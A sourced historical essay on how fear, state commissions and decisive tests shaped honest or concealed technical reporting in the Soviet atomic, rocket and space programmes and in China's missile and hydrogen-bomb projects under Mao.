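The next step was to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel. The Radium Institute had devised a process that should have purified the plutonium by a factor of a million, but in practice the factor was 860. Anyone with the right instruments could see this failure too, and chemists had to develop the process again from scratch.

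The workers' exposure to radiation had much less effect on the schedule. Liya Sokhina, a chemist who arrived at Mayak in 1948, told the veterans' reunion that typical doses across the complex were 100 rad a year. For gamma rays, that is about twenty times the present American limit for nuclear workers. The crew that repaired the reactor may well have received more. After one explosion, Sokhina brushed plutonium dust off the rafters without a mask or gloves. Many of her colleagues died in the 1950s.

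Doctors at Mayak knew that people were falling ill, and Sokhina praised their efforts. But Reed and Kramish report that managers set deadlines to match dates such as Stalin's birthday, whether or not it was safe to proceed. The project had to repair a broken reactor to keep making plutonium, but it could continue when a chemist fell ill because it could hire another.

### Copying the American bomb

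Khariton's laboratory began experiments on a bomb of its own design in the spring of 1948. In 1949 four of its scientists reported, from calculations and experiments, that this design was better than the American one. They were right. The bomb the laboratory tested in 1951 weighed little more than half as much as the copy of the American bomb and had about twice the power. Shamberg gives its yield as 38,000 tons of TNT and says the first five bombs in the series weighed three tons each.

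The project still tested the American design first, though accounts differ on who decided this. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Beria insisted on an exact copy. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose it because they were under pressure to work quickly. Shamberg quotes Khariton as calling any other choice "simply flippant" at a time of such tension with the United States. But Shamberg adds that Stalin and his aides did not believe Soviet scientists could produce an original design. The scientists and the leadership may both have wanted to copy the American bomb, for different reasons.

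Choosing the American design was sensible because it had already exploded, while the Soviet design existed only on paper and in partial experiments. But the choice slowed work on the better bomb. A designer who fears prison has a strong reason to prefer a proven device to a superior one, and his caution can be hard to distinguish from good judgment. Stalin's engineers could tell him that their own bomb was better, but they could not easily ask him to risk relying on it.

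Copying also let Beria check the scientists' work against Fuchs's description. If their calculations disagreed with it, somebody had to explain why. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books (1995), notes that Khariton's team also had to verify everything Fuchs supplied, because they could not be sure he was reliable.

### The hydrogen bomb that did not work

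Intelligence was a much worse guide to the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms. Soviet physicists proposed one in 1946. Their first concept, the *truba* or "tube", would have used liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as fuel. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a similar weapon, but they turned out to be misleading.

The project's leaders put two groups on the problem. Only Yakov Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's material. The other was Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, then a junior researcher. According to Peierls, Kurchatov asked Tamm to check Zeldovich's calculations, and Tamm's group concluded that the design would not work. Sakharov then proposed alternating layers of light and heavy elements, a design known as the *sloika* or "layer cake". A bomb of this design exploded with a force of about 400,000 tons of TNT on 12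 August 1953.

Tamm's group, which worked without the intelligence, had found the better idea and could say that the other group's idea was bad. Yet the project dropped the tube only in 1954, about six years after Tamm's group began work and after both Stalin and Beria had died. Perhaps the early calculations were less conclusive than Peierls makes them sound. It may also be that nobody needed to argue against the tube, since a physicist could recommend the layer cake without calling the tube a failure.

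The delay fits the idea that a decisive test helps get bad news reported. The tube never reached a test date that would have forced somebody to admit that it was hopeless. Because there was money for both designs, continuing the bad one was easier for everyone involved than announcing its end.

### Punishments, honours and protection

Soviet physicists told a story that Beria decided the honours for the 1949 test by using a list of punishments he had drawn up in case the bomb failed. Those he would have had shot supposedly became Heroes of Socialist Labour, the highest civilian honour, and those due for long prison terms received lesser medals.

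Stalin made 33 people Heroes of Socialist Labour, and Khariton also received a million roubles, a car and two houses, but the evidence for the punishments is poor. Shamberg's account of them comes from Khariton and Yuri Smirnov, a younger bomb designer, who attribute it to veterans said to have overheard conversations. Peierls states as a fact that Stalin and Beria had a list of scientists to arrest. Holloway, whose book Peierls was reviewing, says that nobody has ever found such a list and that he does not think the story is true. The graded honours are not evidence of a matching list of executions, because any ranking of people by importance would produce them.

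Holloway still finds the story revealing, because the scientists believed their lives depended on the test. Beria seems to have encouraged this belief. After the explosion he embraced Kurchatov and told him it would have been a great misfortune if the bomb had not worked.

Beria also protected some of the project's scientists. Lev Altshuler, a physicist who worked on the improved bomb, openly defended genetics against Lysenko, and a party group came to investigate him. Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed him. "You really need him?" Beria asked, and then left Altshuler alone. Khariton was criticized in a personnel report for paying too much attention to people's qualifications and too little to their politics, but he kept his job. The project also sheltered Jewish physicists during an antisemitic campaign. Some asked for and received a written guarantee that universities would admit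 their children.

This protected people from ideological attack only as long as Beria found them useful. It did not protect them from punishment for technical failure, which was most likely to come from Beria himself. Fear and a decisive test explain honest technical reports better than kindness does. Engineers who knew that a bomb had to explode in front of Beria had little to gain by hiding a flaw until then, and some who admitted one were given experts and equipment. But most of this evidence comes from people whose project succeeded, which weakens it. Nobody knows what Beria would have done to Kikoin if the enrichment plant had never worked, or to Khariton after a failed test.

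### Espionage and resources

Honest reporting may not have mattered very much. Stalin had a working design from abroad and was willing to spend almost anything, which was perhaps enough to build the bomb.

In the 1990s some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that they, not the physicists, were the true fathers of the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov reject this in *The Khariton version* (1993). Both men had reputations to defend, but Vladimir Barkovsky, who had run scientific spying in London during the war, largely agreed with them. He told the veterans' reunion that intelligence saved time but that it was virtually impossible to steal the details of reprocessing fuel, working plutonium or making the weapon. The project had some of its worst failures in those areas, and someone had to find out what had caused them.

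By several accounts, the American design saved the Soviet project about a year. Even with this help, the project took 32 months from its first working reactor to its first bomb test, compared with 31 for the Americans. The hydrogen bombs are stronger evidence that the physicists could manage without stolen designs. Holloway finds no sign that intelligence contributed to Sakharov's "layer cake" design, and he thinks Soviet scientists also worked out the more powerful two-stage bomb of November 1955 themselves.

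The resources are harder to discount as a reason for the project's success. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, including miners in Eastern Europe. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on building the Mayak complex in 1947 and 1948. Shamberg's own list of reasons for the success includes pre-war physics, top priority, a large arms industry, intelligence and brutal intimidation, but not honest reporting.

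But the project's money also made candour easier. The project could pay for both plutonium and uranium, so the failure of the enrichment plant did not delay the first bomb. Kikoin had to give Beria bad news about the plant, but he did not have to tell him that there would be no bomb. The project could also pay for two hydrogen bomb groups, which let Tamm's physicists find fault with one design and offer another.

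## Soviet rockets and spacecraft: failures admitted and warnings overridden

In June 1938 Stalin's secret police arrested Sergei Korolev, an engineer who was developing rockets for the army and would later launch the first satellite. In 1957 his new missile failed repeatedly in front of a government commission, but he was not arrested.

### Engineers and airmen under Stalin

*Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) links Korolev's arrest to the fall of his institute's patron, Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, whom Stalin had executed in 1937. The police then shot the institute's former director and his deputy. The deputy had named the rocket engine designer Valentin Glushko under torture. Korolev drew suspicion to himself by saying publicly that he could not believe Glushko was a saboteur, and four senior colleagues signed a letter denouncing Korolev.

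The police accused Korolev of destroying an experimental rocket-plane that stood intact in the institute's hangar. They also held him and Glushko responsible for every error and disruption at the test stands. Korolev confessed after beatings and was sentenced to ten years. By August 1939 he was digging in a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where he lost half his teeth to scurvy. Of the 600 prisoners in the camp when he arrived, 200 were still alive when he left in December. Beria, the new head of the secret police, had reopened his case to look humane. Korolev spent the next few years in prison design bureaus, working on aircraft and rocket engines.

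If the police treat test-stand accidents as sabotage, an engineer who admits that his engine exploded gives them evidence against himself. Korolev's arrest could therefore have discouraged honest reports, even though nobody accused him of giving Stalin bad news.

Pavel Rychagov, the head of the air force, reportedly complained to Stalin at a meeting in April 1941 that pilots were flying in "coffins". Back to Normandy, an amateur history website, dates the remark to 9 April. The story seems to come from Admiral Ivan Isakov, who told it to the writer Konstantin Simonov about twenty years later, so the wording depends on one man's memory. Rychagov lost his post within days. The police arrested him in June, just after the German invasion, and shot him in October.

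The remark may not have caused his death, since the police were arresting other air force commanders and the Germans had just destroyed much of the air force on the ground. But Stalin needed working aircraft in 1941 at least as badly as he later needed a bomb, and it was still not safe to tell him that the aircraft were bad.

### State commissions and telemetry

By the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, a different system governed missile tests. The government appointed a temporary state commission for each important weapon to supervise the test flights, investigate failures and report to the party leaders. The commission for the R-7, the first intercontinental missile, had fourteen members. Vasily Ryabikov, who oversaw the missile industry, chaired it, and Korolev was a deputy chairman and the technical leader. The other members were three military men, four officials from industry and government,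 and five other chief designers, each of whom ran his own organisation. Glushko, for example, supplied the engines, and Nikolai Pilyugin supplied part of the guidance system.

Chertok, one of Korolev's senior designers, writes in his memoirs, *Rockets and People*, that chief designers were personally responsible to the state for results and in return had a good deal of professional autonomy. Ministers usually supported the technical proposals of the designers' council, and Chertok sums up what the designers wanted from officials as "Help, but don't interfere!" He also warns that memoir writers tend to exaggerate their own part, and his picture of a self-governing technical elite may be flattering for the same reason.

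The rocket transmitted measurements by radio (telemetry), so the commission did not have to rely on the designers' word about a flight. Nine ground stations covered the first 800 kilometres of the R-7's route, and six more stood near the target in Kamchatka, about 6,500 kilometres from the launch site. In the engineer's choice described earlier, telemetry raises the chance that investigators will trace a flaw to the person who hid it. Putting rival designers on the commission probably raised it further. A fault that was not in Glushko's engines might be in Pilyugin's guidance system, so each man had a reason to examine the other's explanation closely.

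### The R-7's failures in 1957

The first R-7 missile took off on 15 May 1957 with four boosters strapped around a central core. One booster's engine stopped after 98 seconds, the booster broke away, and the missile disintegrated. The chief designer of the telemetry system kept shouting for almost 300 seconds that all was well, because signals were still coming in. Investigators later found that leaking fuel had started a fire almost at launch.

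A second missile failed to leave the ground in three attempts between 9 and 11 June because Korolev's own bureau had fitted a valve in the wrong position. Siddiqi writes that Korolev tried every trick to obscure this. When he could not blame another bureau, he usually buried the problem in technical language, but Ryabikov saw through it. "What a cunning man you are, Sergey Pavlovich!" he reportedly said, and complained that Korolev kept all the perfume for his own mistakes. Siddiqi takes the quote from a biography of Korolev by the journalist Yaroslav Golovanov, so the words may not be exact.

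Everyone at the launch site could see that the missile had not flown, so Korolev could hide only whose fault it was. A decisive test does not by itself show who was at fault, and settling that took a chairman who understood the report.

A third missile took off on 12 July. It began to spin, and after 33 seconds all four boosters came off.

Khrushchev, who by then led the country, took the failures calmly. He had spoken to Korolev only once before the first launch, and he told his son that Korolev would call if he needed anything. When he heard about the May failure, he was silent and pensive, but he accepted that accidents were inevitable in such a complex project. Much of what historians know about his private reactions comes from the affectionate memoirs of his son Sergei.

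After the July failure, Korolev faced severe criticism from other senior officials, and there was talk of curtailing the whole programme. Some people said behind his back that the missile's 32 combustion chambers could never work together. "Things are very, very bad," he wrote to his wife on 23 July. Anatoly Abramov, who designed launch complexes for him, later recalled that Korolev stayed composed and did not look for scapegoats, although his arrest was still fresh in his mind and the state had not yet formally cleared him. This seems unlike his behaviour in June, when he had tried to disguise the faulty valve. Siddiqi thinks that by July Korolev had stopped playing the bureaus against one another and was asking for their help.

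On 21 August an R-7 flew the full distance to Kamchatka. The heat shield of its dummy warhead broke up on the way down, so the rocket was not yet a usable weapon. But a satellite does not have to survive re-entry, and on 4 October another R-7 put Sputnik into orbit.

The Soviet government had planned to launch its first satellite in April or May 1957, but its February decree allowed the launch only after one or two fully successful flights of the R-7 missile. The R-7's failures therefore delayed Sputnik by about five months without anyone having to argue for a delay.

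Khrushchev also gave up little by being patient. He had no other missile that could reach the United States, and he needed the same engineers to build the next one. Nobody had died, and the failures were secret. The commission had even scheduled the first launch for the evening so that American telescopes would be less likely to see it. It is easier for a ruler to forgive engineers after a failure than to delay a launch because of a warning, since a delay means giving up his preferred date to prevent an accident that may never happen.

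Sometimes the commission got a warning that was easy to accept. In August 1960 two dogs, Belka and Strelka, spent a day in orbit in an early version of the Vostok spacecraft. After Belka squirmed and then vomited on the fourth orbit, Vladimir Yazdovsky, the head of the biomedical team, told the commission that the first human flight should last no more than one orbit. Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961 lasted one orbit, which was enough to make him the first man in space.

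### The launch pad explosion of October 1960

The R-7 was a poor weapon, so the Soviet Union needed a replacement. Mikhail Yangel, a rival of Korolev's, had designed one called the R-16. Shortly before the R-16's first launch, Khrushchev boasted to the United Nations that Soviet factories were producing rockets "like sausages from a machine".

Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, chaired the R-16's state commission. He had planned the launch for 23 October 1960, but that evening propellant leaked from the missile. The commission postponed the launch by a day and had workers repair the missile with its tanks full. The propellants were highly toxic and ignited on contact with each other. *Nedelin Disaster*, an article on an aerospace website, reports that the missile also had electrical faults, and that Nedelin refused to drain it because that would have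 delayed the launch by at least several hours.

Thirty minutes before the new launch time, about 200 people, including Nedelin, were still near the pad. When others suggested that he move away, he reportedly asked, "What's there to be afraid of?" Then a stray command, which the control system had no circuit to block, fired the second-stage engine, and the engine set off the propellants in the first stage below. Some people burned to death while hanging in their harnesses. Yangel survived because General Aleksandr Mrykin, who was thinking of giving up smoking, had persuaded him to come into a bunker for a last cigarette.

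Estimates of the death toll vary widely. Siddiqi gives 126 and notes other estimates between 92 and 165, while The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150. The encyclopedia article *Nedelin catastrophe* cites a 1994 report that counted 78 dead, including four who died in hospital. This lower count is consistent with Siddiqi's report that investigators had identified 74 of the dead within four days. But the fire reduced some bodies to ash, so that early list could be incomplete.

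Nedelin stayed beside the missile although he knew it was leaking and full of fuel, so he had not been misled by false reports. His presence probably also made it harder for others to object, since an officer who asked to leave would have been implying that a marshal was reckless.

Yangel reported the disaster to Moscow within minutes. Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader, headed the government's inquiry and decided to punish no one. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, the authorities thought the surviving engineers and technicians had suffered enough by being there. This was a great change from 1938, when a court sentenced Korolev to ten years in a labour camp, partly over a rocket-plane that was undamaged. Leniency was also convenient, because the person most responsible was a dead marshal and a trial would have had to examine why the state's own commission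 had worked on a fuelled missile.

The government was honest about the accident internally but not publicly. Two days later, the newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. Officials told the victims' families to keep quiet. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the official Soviet press first published an account of the accident in 1989.

### Soyuz 1 in April 1967

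Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over the bureau. Its next spacecraft, Soyuz, was years late. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown since March 1965, while the Americans had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. To catch up, the bureau planned a double flight. Vladimir Komarov would take off alone in Soyuz 1, and three cosmonauts would follow a day later in Soyuz 2. The two craft would dock, and two of the Soyuz 2 crew would crawl across to join Komarov.

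Siddiqi's later account of the mission, *Fifty years later* in The Space Review, draws on the flight recordings and on diaries by the people in charge. The bureau had tried three times to fly Soyuz without a crew. In November 1966 the first craft could not orient itself properly for re-entry and was lost. In December an aborted launch ended in an explosion that destroyed the launch pad. In February 1967 searchers recovered the third craft, which had a hole in its heat shield, from the bottom of a lake.

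Mishin's engineers admitted mistakes among themselves. According to RussianSpaceWeb, at a meeting on 9 December 1966 the head of the bureau's factory acknowledged errors in assembling three of the spacecraft, and Mishin named six people as responsible. Those present also learned that no proper records existed of how workers had installed the thrusters. The state commission still saw no obstacle to the next flight five days before its launch window opened.

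In February and March 1967 Mishin asked the organisations involved whether Soyuz was ready to carry people. Most of their engineers said yes. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head at the bureau, objected that the strengthened heat shield needed more testing. The Space Review reports that Anatoly Kirillov, a general at the launch site, and Mrykin, who had been smoking with Yangel when the R-16 exploded, also objected at various meetings. The majority outvoted all three.

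General Nikolai Kamanin, who trained the cosmonauts, did not object. On 25 March the official in charge of the defence industry asked whether the equipment would work smoothly, and Kamanin replied that "we have full confidence that the flight will be successful". On 14 April the technical heads told the state commission about at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft. The next day, according to The Space Review, Kamanin wrote in his diary that he was "not fully confident" the whole programme would succeed, but that he had no "sufficiently weighty grounds" to object. On 20 April the chief designers confirmed that everything would be ready on time.

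The diary helps explain how so many people could have doubts and still approve the flight. Each designer vouched for his own system. Kamanin doubted the mission as a whole, but he could not name a fault serious enough to stop it. He was also reluctant to contradict Mishin, who had repeatedly said that the heat shield was now reliable.

Accounts disagree about how much political pressure mattered. May Day was approaching, and 1967 was the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution. Victor Yevsikov, an engineer who worked on the heat shield, said that the bureau's managers knew Soyuz needed more time but the Communist Party ordered the launch. In a 1990 interview, Mishin complained of officials who shouted "Let's go, let's go!" at exhausted engineers, but he denied that pressure had caused any errors. He said no supervisor would have approved the flight without being certain of his own system.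 Both men had a reason to defend themselves. The votes recorded in The Space Review suggest that most of the engineers had already agreed to the launch, so the party did not have to overrule them.

A more dramatic version appears in Amusing Planet's *Vladimir Komarov* (2021) and many other places. In this version, Soyuz had 203 structural problems, and Gagarin gave a ten-page memo on them to a friend in the KGB, Venyamin Russayev, who tried to pass it up the chain. The story comes from *Starman*, a biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony. Historians consider much of the book's account of the flight grossly inaccurate, according to Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors*. According to Gizmodo's *What Really Happened to Cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov*, Robert Krulwich, the journalist who made the story widely known, later said that Doran and Bizony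 might never have met Russayev. One of them replied in SpaceNews that they had interviewed him.

Even if they did, the account of the memo rests on one former KGB officer's recollection. The 101 anomalies are much better documented, because the engineers reported them openly to the body that was deciding whether to launch. Mishin also telephoned Brezhnev and Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary responsible for space, on the day of that meeting. Ustinov expressed some anxiety about the flight but did not stop it.

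Komarov took off on 23 April. One of his spacecraft's two solar panels did not open, a sensor he needed to point the spacecraft had fogged up, and another navigation system malfunctioned. The commission had agreed beforehand to call off Soyuz 2 if Soyuz 1 was short of power, and it did so within hours. Two of the Soyuz 2 cosmonauts complained that the commission was too cautious. The decision almost certainly saved their lives, because their spacecraft probably had the same defect that later killed Komarov.

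On 24 April, Soyuz 1's main parachute stuck in its container. The reserve parachute tangled with a smaller one that was still attached, and the capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour.

None of the three dissenters had predicted the parachute failure. Engineers had tested the parachute system in at least four drops without finding the fault. The three uncrewed missions could not have revealed it either, because one craft was lost before landing, one never took off, and the hole in the third had let the air pressure equalise. But another uncrewed flight would probably have crashed the same way, with nobody on board, so the delay Prudnikov wanted might have saved Komarov even though Prudnikov was worried about a different part.

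### The Soyuz 1 inquiry

Three days after the crash, the government set up an accident commission with seven sub-commissions. Ustinov led it, although he had pressed for the flight, and Mishin was a member. By June, one sub-commission had concluded that the difference in air pressure between the cabin and the parachute container had squeezed the container and jammed the parachute.

Chertok later published another explanation that had circulated among the engineers. In this version, technicians at Mishin's own factory had skipped a step when they baked the heat shield, and resin had left the inside of the parachute container rough and sticky. Some of the factory's workers angrily denied it. The Space Review suggests that people kept this version unofficial to protect their jobs. The commission's remedies included a wider, conical container with polished inside walls, which would have helped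 under either explanation.

Fyodor Tkachev, the chief parachute designer, lost his job in 1968 after two more parachutes failed in tests. If the unofficial explanation is correct, the Soyuz 1 accident was not his fault. Another senior designer also lost his post, though he had not worked directly on preparing the flight. Neither man went to a camp. But an engineer who saw this could reasonably conclude that he might be blamed for an accident whatever he had done, and that he would be safer if investigators blamed someone else.

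### The N1 moon rocket

The N1, the rocket meant to take a Soviet cosmonaut to the Moon, had thirty engines in its first stage. Before the R-7 flew, engineers had clamped its complete first and second stages to a test stand and fired them. A stand for the N1's enormous first stage would have been expensive and taken years to build, and Korolev decided to do without one. According to colleagues' memoirs, Leonid Voskresensky, Korolev's deputy for testing, argued hard for the stand and lost.

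The early engines could not be used again after firing, so the factory fired a sample from each batch, one engine at a time, and installed the rest untested. All thirty engines of a first stage never ran together before launch.

All four N1 launches failed while the first stage was firing. On 21 February 1969 a fire broke out near the engines, and the control system shut them all down about 70 seconds into the flight. On 3 July the second rocket fell back onto its pad moments after take-off and destroyed it. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* attributes this to a bolt that a technician had overlooked, which got into an engine's oxygen pump and made it explode. In June 1971 the third rocket rolled out of control, and in November 1972 the fourth broke up after 107 seconds, shortly before its first stage was due to finish firing.

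The thirty engines affected one another in ways the engineers had not foreseen, and a test stand would probably have exposed some of these problems without using up a whole moon rocket each time. But a successful test of one stage would not have ruled out the July explosion, because a loose bolt can get into one rocket and not the next. Nobody concealed the faults from Korolev, who had decided not to pay for the test that might have found them.

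Soviet leaders tolerated the N1 rocket's failures for more than five years after its first launch. They had less reason to tolerate them after July 1969, when American astronauts landed on the Moon less than three weeks after an N1 destroyed its launch pad. In his introduction to the fourth volume of Chertok's *Rockets and People* (2011), Siddiqi describes the Soviet moon programme as a secret known to few people. Because of this secrecy, Soviet leaders could abandon the rocket without admitting that it had existed.

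In May 1974 the leadership dismissed Mishin and put Glushko in charge of the bureau. In a 1939 letter from Kolyma, Korolev had accused Glushko of slandering him, and in the early 1960s the two had quarrelled so badly over fuels that Glushko did not build the N1's engines. Glushko stopped work on the rocket almost at once. Two more N1s were nearly ready, with improved engines that workers could test before installing. Mishin's engineers expected to launch the first within months, but Glushko did not let them, so they never found out whether they had fixed the first stage.

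## China's missiles and nuclear weapons under Mao

In March 1962, the first missile that Chinese engineers had designed themselves failed in flight. The government responded by funding ground-test facilities, which Korolev did without on the N1. Four years earlier, the same government had believed harvest reports that any farmer would have known were false.

### Nie Rongzhen as protector

Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, returned to China in October 1955 after the United States deported him. In February 1956 he sent the leadership a proposal for an aviation and rocket industry. Science and Technology Daily (2015) records that Premier Zhou Enlai chaired a meeting in March that created a commission to run the industry, with Marshal Nie Rongzhen as chairman and Qian as a member. In October China founded a missile research organisation, the Fifth Academy,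 under Qian.

Nie ran defence science from 1958 to 1970. *China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014) describes him and Zhou as guardians of the missile programme. Political campaigns had made educated people suspect, so Nie had the academy's scientists classed as workers. He also reserved five-sixths of their working hours for research, limiting the time they had to spend on politics and manual labour. In 1961 he stopped officials from expelling recruits on political grounds. During the famine of those years, the navy and four military regions sent food to the academy for its technical staff only.

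Erickson takes much of this from official Chinese histories, including one by Nie's own former commission, so it may flatter him.

### The Dongfeng-2

The Soviet Union had supplied missiles, blueprints and experts, but its last advisers left in August 1960. That November China launched its own copy of the Soviet R-2 missile. The Dongfeng-2 was meant to improve on the R-2, but its designers did not yet understand how the parts of a missile affect one another. A long missile bends and vibrates in flight, and in March 1962 these vibrations damaged the Dongfeng-2's engine structure, which was too weak. Engineers can easily miss such a fault if they check each part separately.

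Nie told workers at the test base that failure was a necessary part of developing technology, and quoted the proverb "A fall into the pit, a gain in your wit". Qian flew in to direct the investigation. The party's Central Committee studied the report on the failure, and Zhou and Deng Xiaoping supported the programme. The government moved money from other fields to missiles and sped up construction of the academy's test facilities. The engineers tightened their testing and quality control and paid more attention to the design of the missile as a whole. On 29 June 1964 a Dongfeng-2 flew successfully, and all eight tests in 1964 and 1965 succeeded.

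Like the reactor breakdown at Mayak, the crash was too obvious to hide, so it is weak evidence of candour. But it probably affected what engineers reported afterwards. They had seen that Nie did not punish failure, and the new facilities let them find faults on the ground, where they were easier to admit.

### Missed targets for the hydrogen bomb

On 16 October 1964 China exploded its first atomic bomb at Lop Nor, in the north-western desert. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Factory’ emerges from cloud of secrecy* describes thousands of people at Factory 221, the weapons plant in Qinghai province, running onto the grasslands in joy. Most of the 30,000 people stationed there did not know that they had built the bomb.

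The leaders now wanted a hydrogen bomb. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, reconstructs what happened from Chinese memoirs and biographies. In November 1964 Zhou asked Liu Jie, the minister for the nuclear industry, when the bomb would be ready. Liu said there was much his scientists still did not understand and that they would probably need three to five years. Zhou replied that five years was too long, and Mao thought even three was too slow. The ministry aimed to test a one-tonne warhead with the force of a million tons of TNT by 1968.

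The physicists spent the next five months finding out their ideas did not work. In July 1965 the ministry told the special committee, which Zhou chaired, that it would need two steps instead of one, beginning with a much heavier bomb for an aircraft to carry. The ministry added that it had no plutonium or tritium and might need more theoretical research. It had promised that the heavier bomb would have a yield of a million tons, but the designers later found they could get only 700,000. The committee accepted the lower figure.

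These reports are better evidence of candour than the Dongfeng-2 crash, because Zhou could not have seen the shortfall himself before a test. The project had also just produced an atomic bomb, which must have made it easier to ask for patience.

The physicists also checked results that looked good. In the autumn of 1965 the theorist Yu Min and more than fifty others went to Shanghai to use a computer there. When a calculation by the programmer Liu Yuqin gave a yield of three million tons, people in the computer room shouted that they had "found a new world". Yu and two colleagues checked the input and found that Liu had entered twenty times too much fusion fuel. The mistake was still useful, because it suggested that the fuel had to be much denser. By early November Yu had worked out how to compress the fuel with the energy of an atomic bomb.

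### False harvests and Qian's article

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to collectivise the countryside and multiply its output. Local officials competed to announce record harvests, which the newspapers called "satellites". In June one county in Henan province claimed 3,530 jin (1,765 kg) of wheat from a single mu (a fifteenth of a hectare). That is about 26 tonnes per hectare, more than twice a very good modern harvest.

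Four days later Qian published an article called "How much grain will a mu yield?" An essay on the Chinese news site Huanqiu quotes his calculation. He assumed that plants could use 30 per cent of the sunlight that falls on a field in a year, and that a fifth of what they made with it would be edible grain. Qian concluded that a mu would yield more than 40,000 jin, and added that this was not empty talk.

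Qian's mistake was to use 30 per cent. Crops in a field store roughly 1 per cent of the year's sunlight, and that figure reduces his estimate from 40,000 jin to about 1,300, or 10 tonnes per hectare.

Qian was not a crop scientist, but he could have looked this up. If he had overestimated a rocket engine's thrust thirtyfold, the rocket would not have left the pad. But nobody was going to make him produce 40,000 jin of wheat, and doubting the harvest reports was dangerous a year after a campaign against "rightists" had punished many intellectuals for criticising the party. It is hard to know whether he was afraid, ambitious or careless. Chinese readers have had particular trouble finding out about his later life. In *历史研究遭遇政治规矩*, Hua and Wang compared the 2011 Beijing edition of Iris Chang's biography of Qian with the original and found that the cuts grew heavier as the story approached his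 return to China, and that the last chapter was missing.

The government claimed a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tons, more than double the previous year's. Time magazine reported that the government was still cutting city dwellers' grain rations. Luo (2006) writes in *一九五八年至一九六二年粮食产销的几个问题* that boasting seriously falsified the 1958 statistics, and that the state kept taking large amounts of grain until 1960 although harvests began falling in 1959. Tens of millions died in the famine.

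By the spring of 1959 Mao knew something was wrong. In April, in *Intra Party Correspondence*, Mao (1959) told officials at every level down to the production team to ignore their superiors' targets and go by what was possible. But when Peng Dehuai, the defence minister who had called for missiles in 1956, criticised the Great Leap in a letter to Mao that July, Mao dismissed him. The dismissal gave officials a stronger reason to hide a poor harvest than Mao's April instructions had given them to report it.

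The weapons programme depended on the same grain. *大躍進中的糧食問題*, an article on grain in the Great Leap, quotes Liu Shaoqi, China's president, as saying in 1962 that if peasants ate their fill before the state bought its share, workers, teachers and scientists would have nothing to eat and defence construction would have to stop. The missile engineers could work through the famine partly because the state took food from people who had no one to protect them.

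### The Cultural Revolution

In 1966 Mao called on students and workers to attack officials and experts who lacked revolutionary spirit. This undermined the protection Nie had provided, which depended on officials obeying him. Nie also came under attack. Rival factions formed in the nuclear ministry and in the missile ministry, which had absorbed the Fifth Academy.

Yao Tongbin ran the missile programme's materials institute. He had trained in Britain, and Zhou had once named him as one of the valuable specialists who had returned from abroad. On 8 June 1968, members of a faction in the missile ministry beat him to death. They were fighting a political battle in which a foreign education counted against him, and were not punishing him for reporting a technical failure.

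That year Zhou told the soldiers in control of the ministry to list experts for the state to protect, and he sent bodyguards to some of them. Erickson, citing Chang's biography, writes that only fifty top scientists in Beijing received state protection, including Qian. Zhou also had officials protect the people working on China's first satellite. Engineers now needed to be on a list to be safe, whereas under Nie they had been safe because of where they worked.

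The turmoil also made technical reports less useful. Erickson describes missile managers who mishandled failed engine tests and would not accept their experts' judgment. In 1970, a demand that solid rocket propellant reach the best foreign standard within three years stopped work on a more practical propellant.

The official histories behind this account have a motive to blame failures on the Cultural Revolution. Erickson, who draws on them, says that the Gang of Four (the radicals around Mao's wife, Jiang Qing) and their agents hastily launched a rocket in July 1979 despite signs of engine trouble, although the four had been under arrest since October 1976.

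Despite the turmoil, several major tests succeeded:

- On 27 October 1966 a Dongfeng-2A carried a live nuclear warhead about 800 kilometres, over an area where 10,000 civilians lived, and the warhead exploded above its target. In one story, Red Guards launched this missile without permission. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* rebuts it. Zhou had chaired the meeting that approved the test in March 1966, after the technical institutions presented evidence that it could work.
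- On 28 December 1966 a reduced version of Yu's hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 122,000 tons, with Nie supervising.
- On 17 June 1967 the full bomb exploded with a force of 3.3 million tons. The physicists had brought the date forward to beat France, and Zhang writes that this goal eased the divisions among them.
- In April 1970 China put its first satellite into orbit.

The December 1966 test also involved a report of danger. The bomb was to explode on a tower, close enough to the ground to spread a lot of radioactive dust. The test site's leaders suggested covering the ground around the tower with crushed stone and concrete, hoping to cut the fallout by about two-thirds. The designers also kept the yield low, partly for the same reason. These precautions were easy to take, and the test could still prove that Yu's design worked.

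### The persecutions at Factory 221

The worst violence at the Qinghai weapons factory came after its greatest success, in a campaign to find class enemies that began in 1969. According to *The Agony of Jinyintan* (Yin, 2021), investigators persecuted more than 4,000 employees in two years and looked into 90 per cent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. Torture left more than 310 people injured or disabled. More than 40 killed themselves, and the authorities executed five. The text is a translation of an article that Yin, a former Qinghai police official, published in China in 2012. He took his figures from a 2010 article by Wang Jingheng.

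Wei Shijie, a physicist who worked at the factory, gives similar numbers in The Independent's *Plant 221*. He estimates that officials detained and interrogated about 4,000 people, and that about 50 died by execution, beating or suicide. Wei watched interrogators club Qian Jin, one of the factory's leading scientists, who died a few days later. His estimates may not be independent of Wang's, but he saw some of the violence himself. The museum on the site does not mention these deaths.

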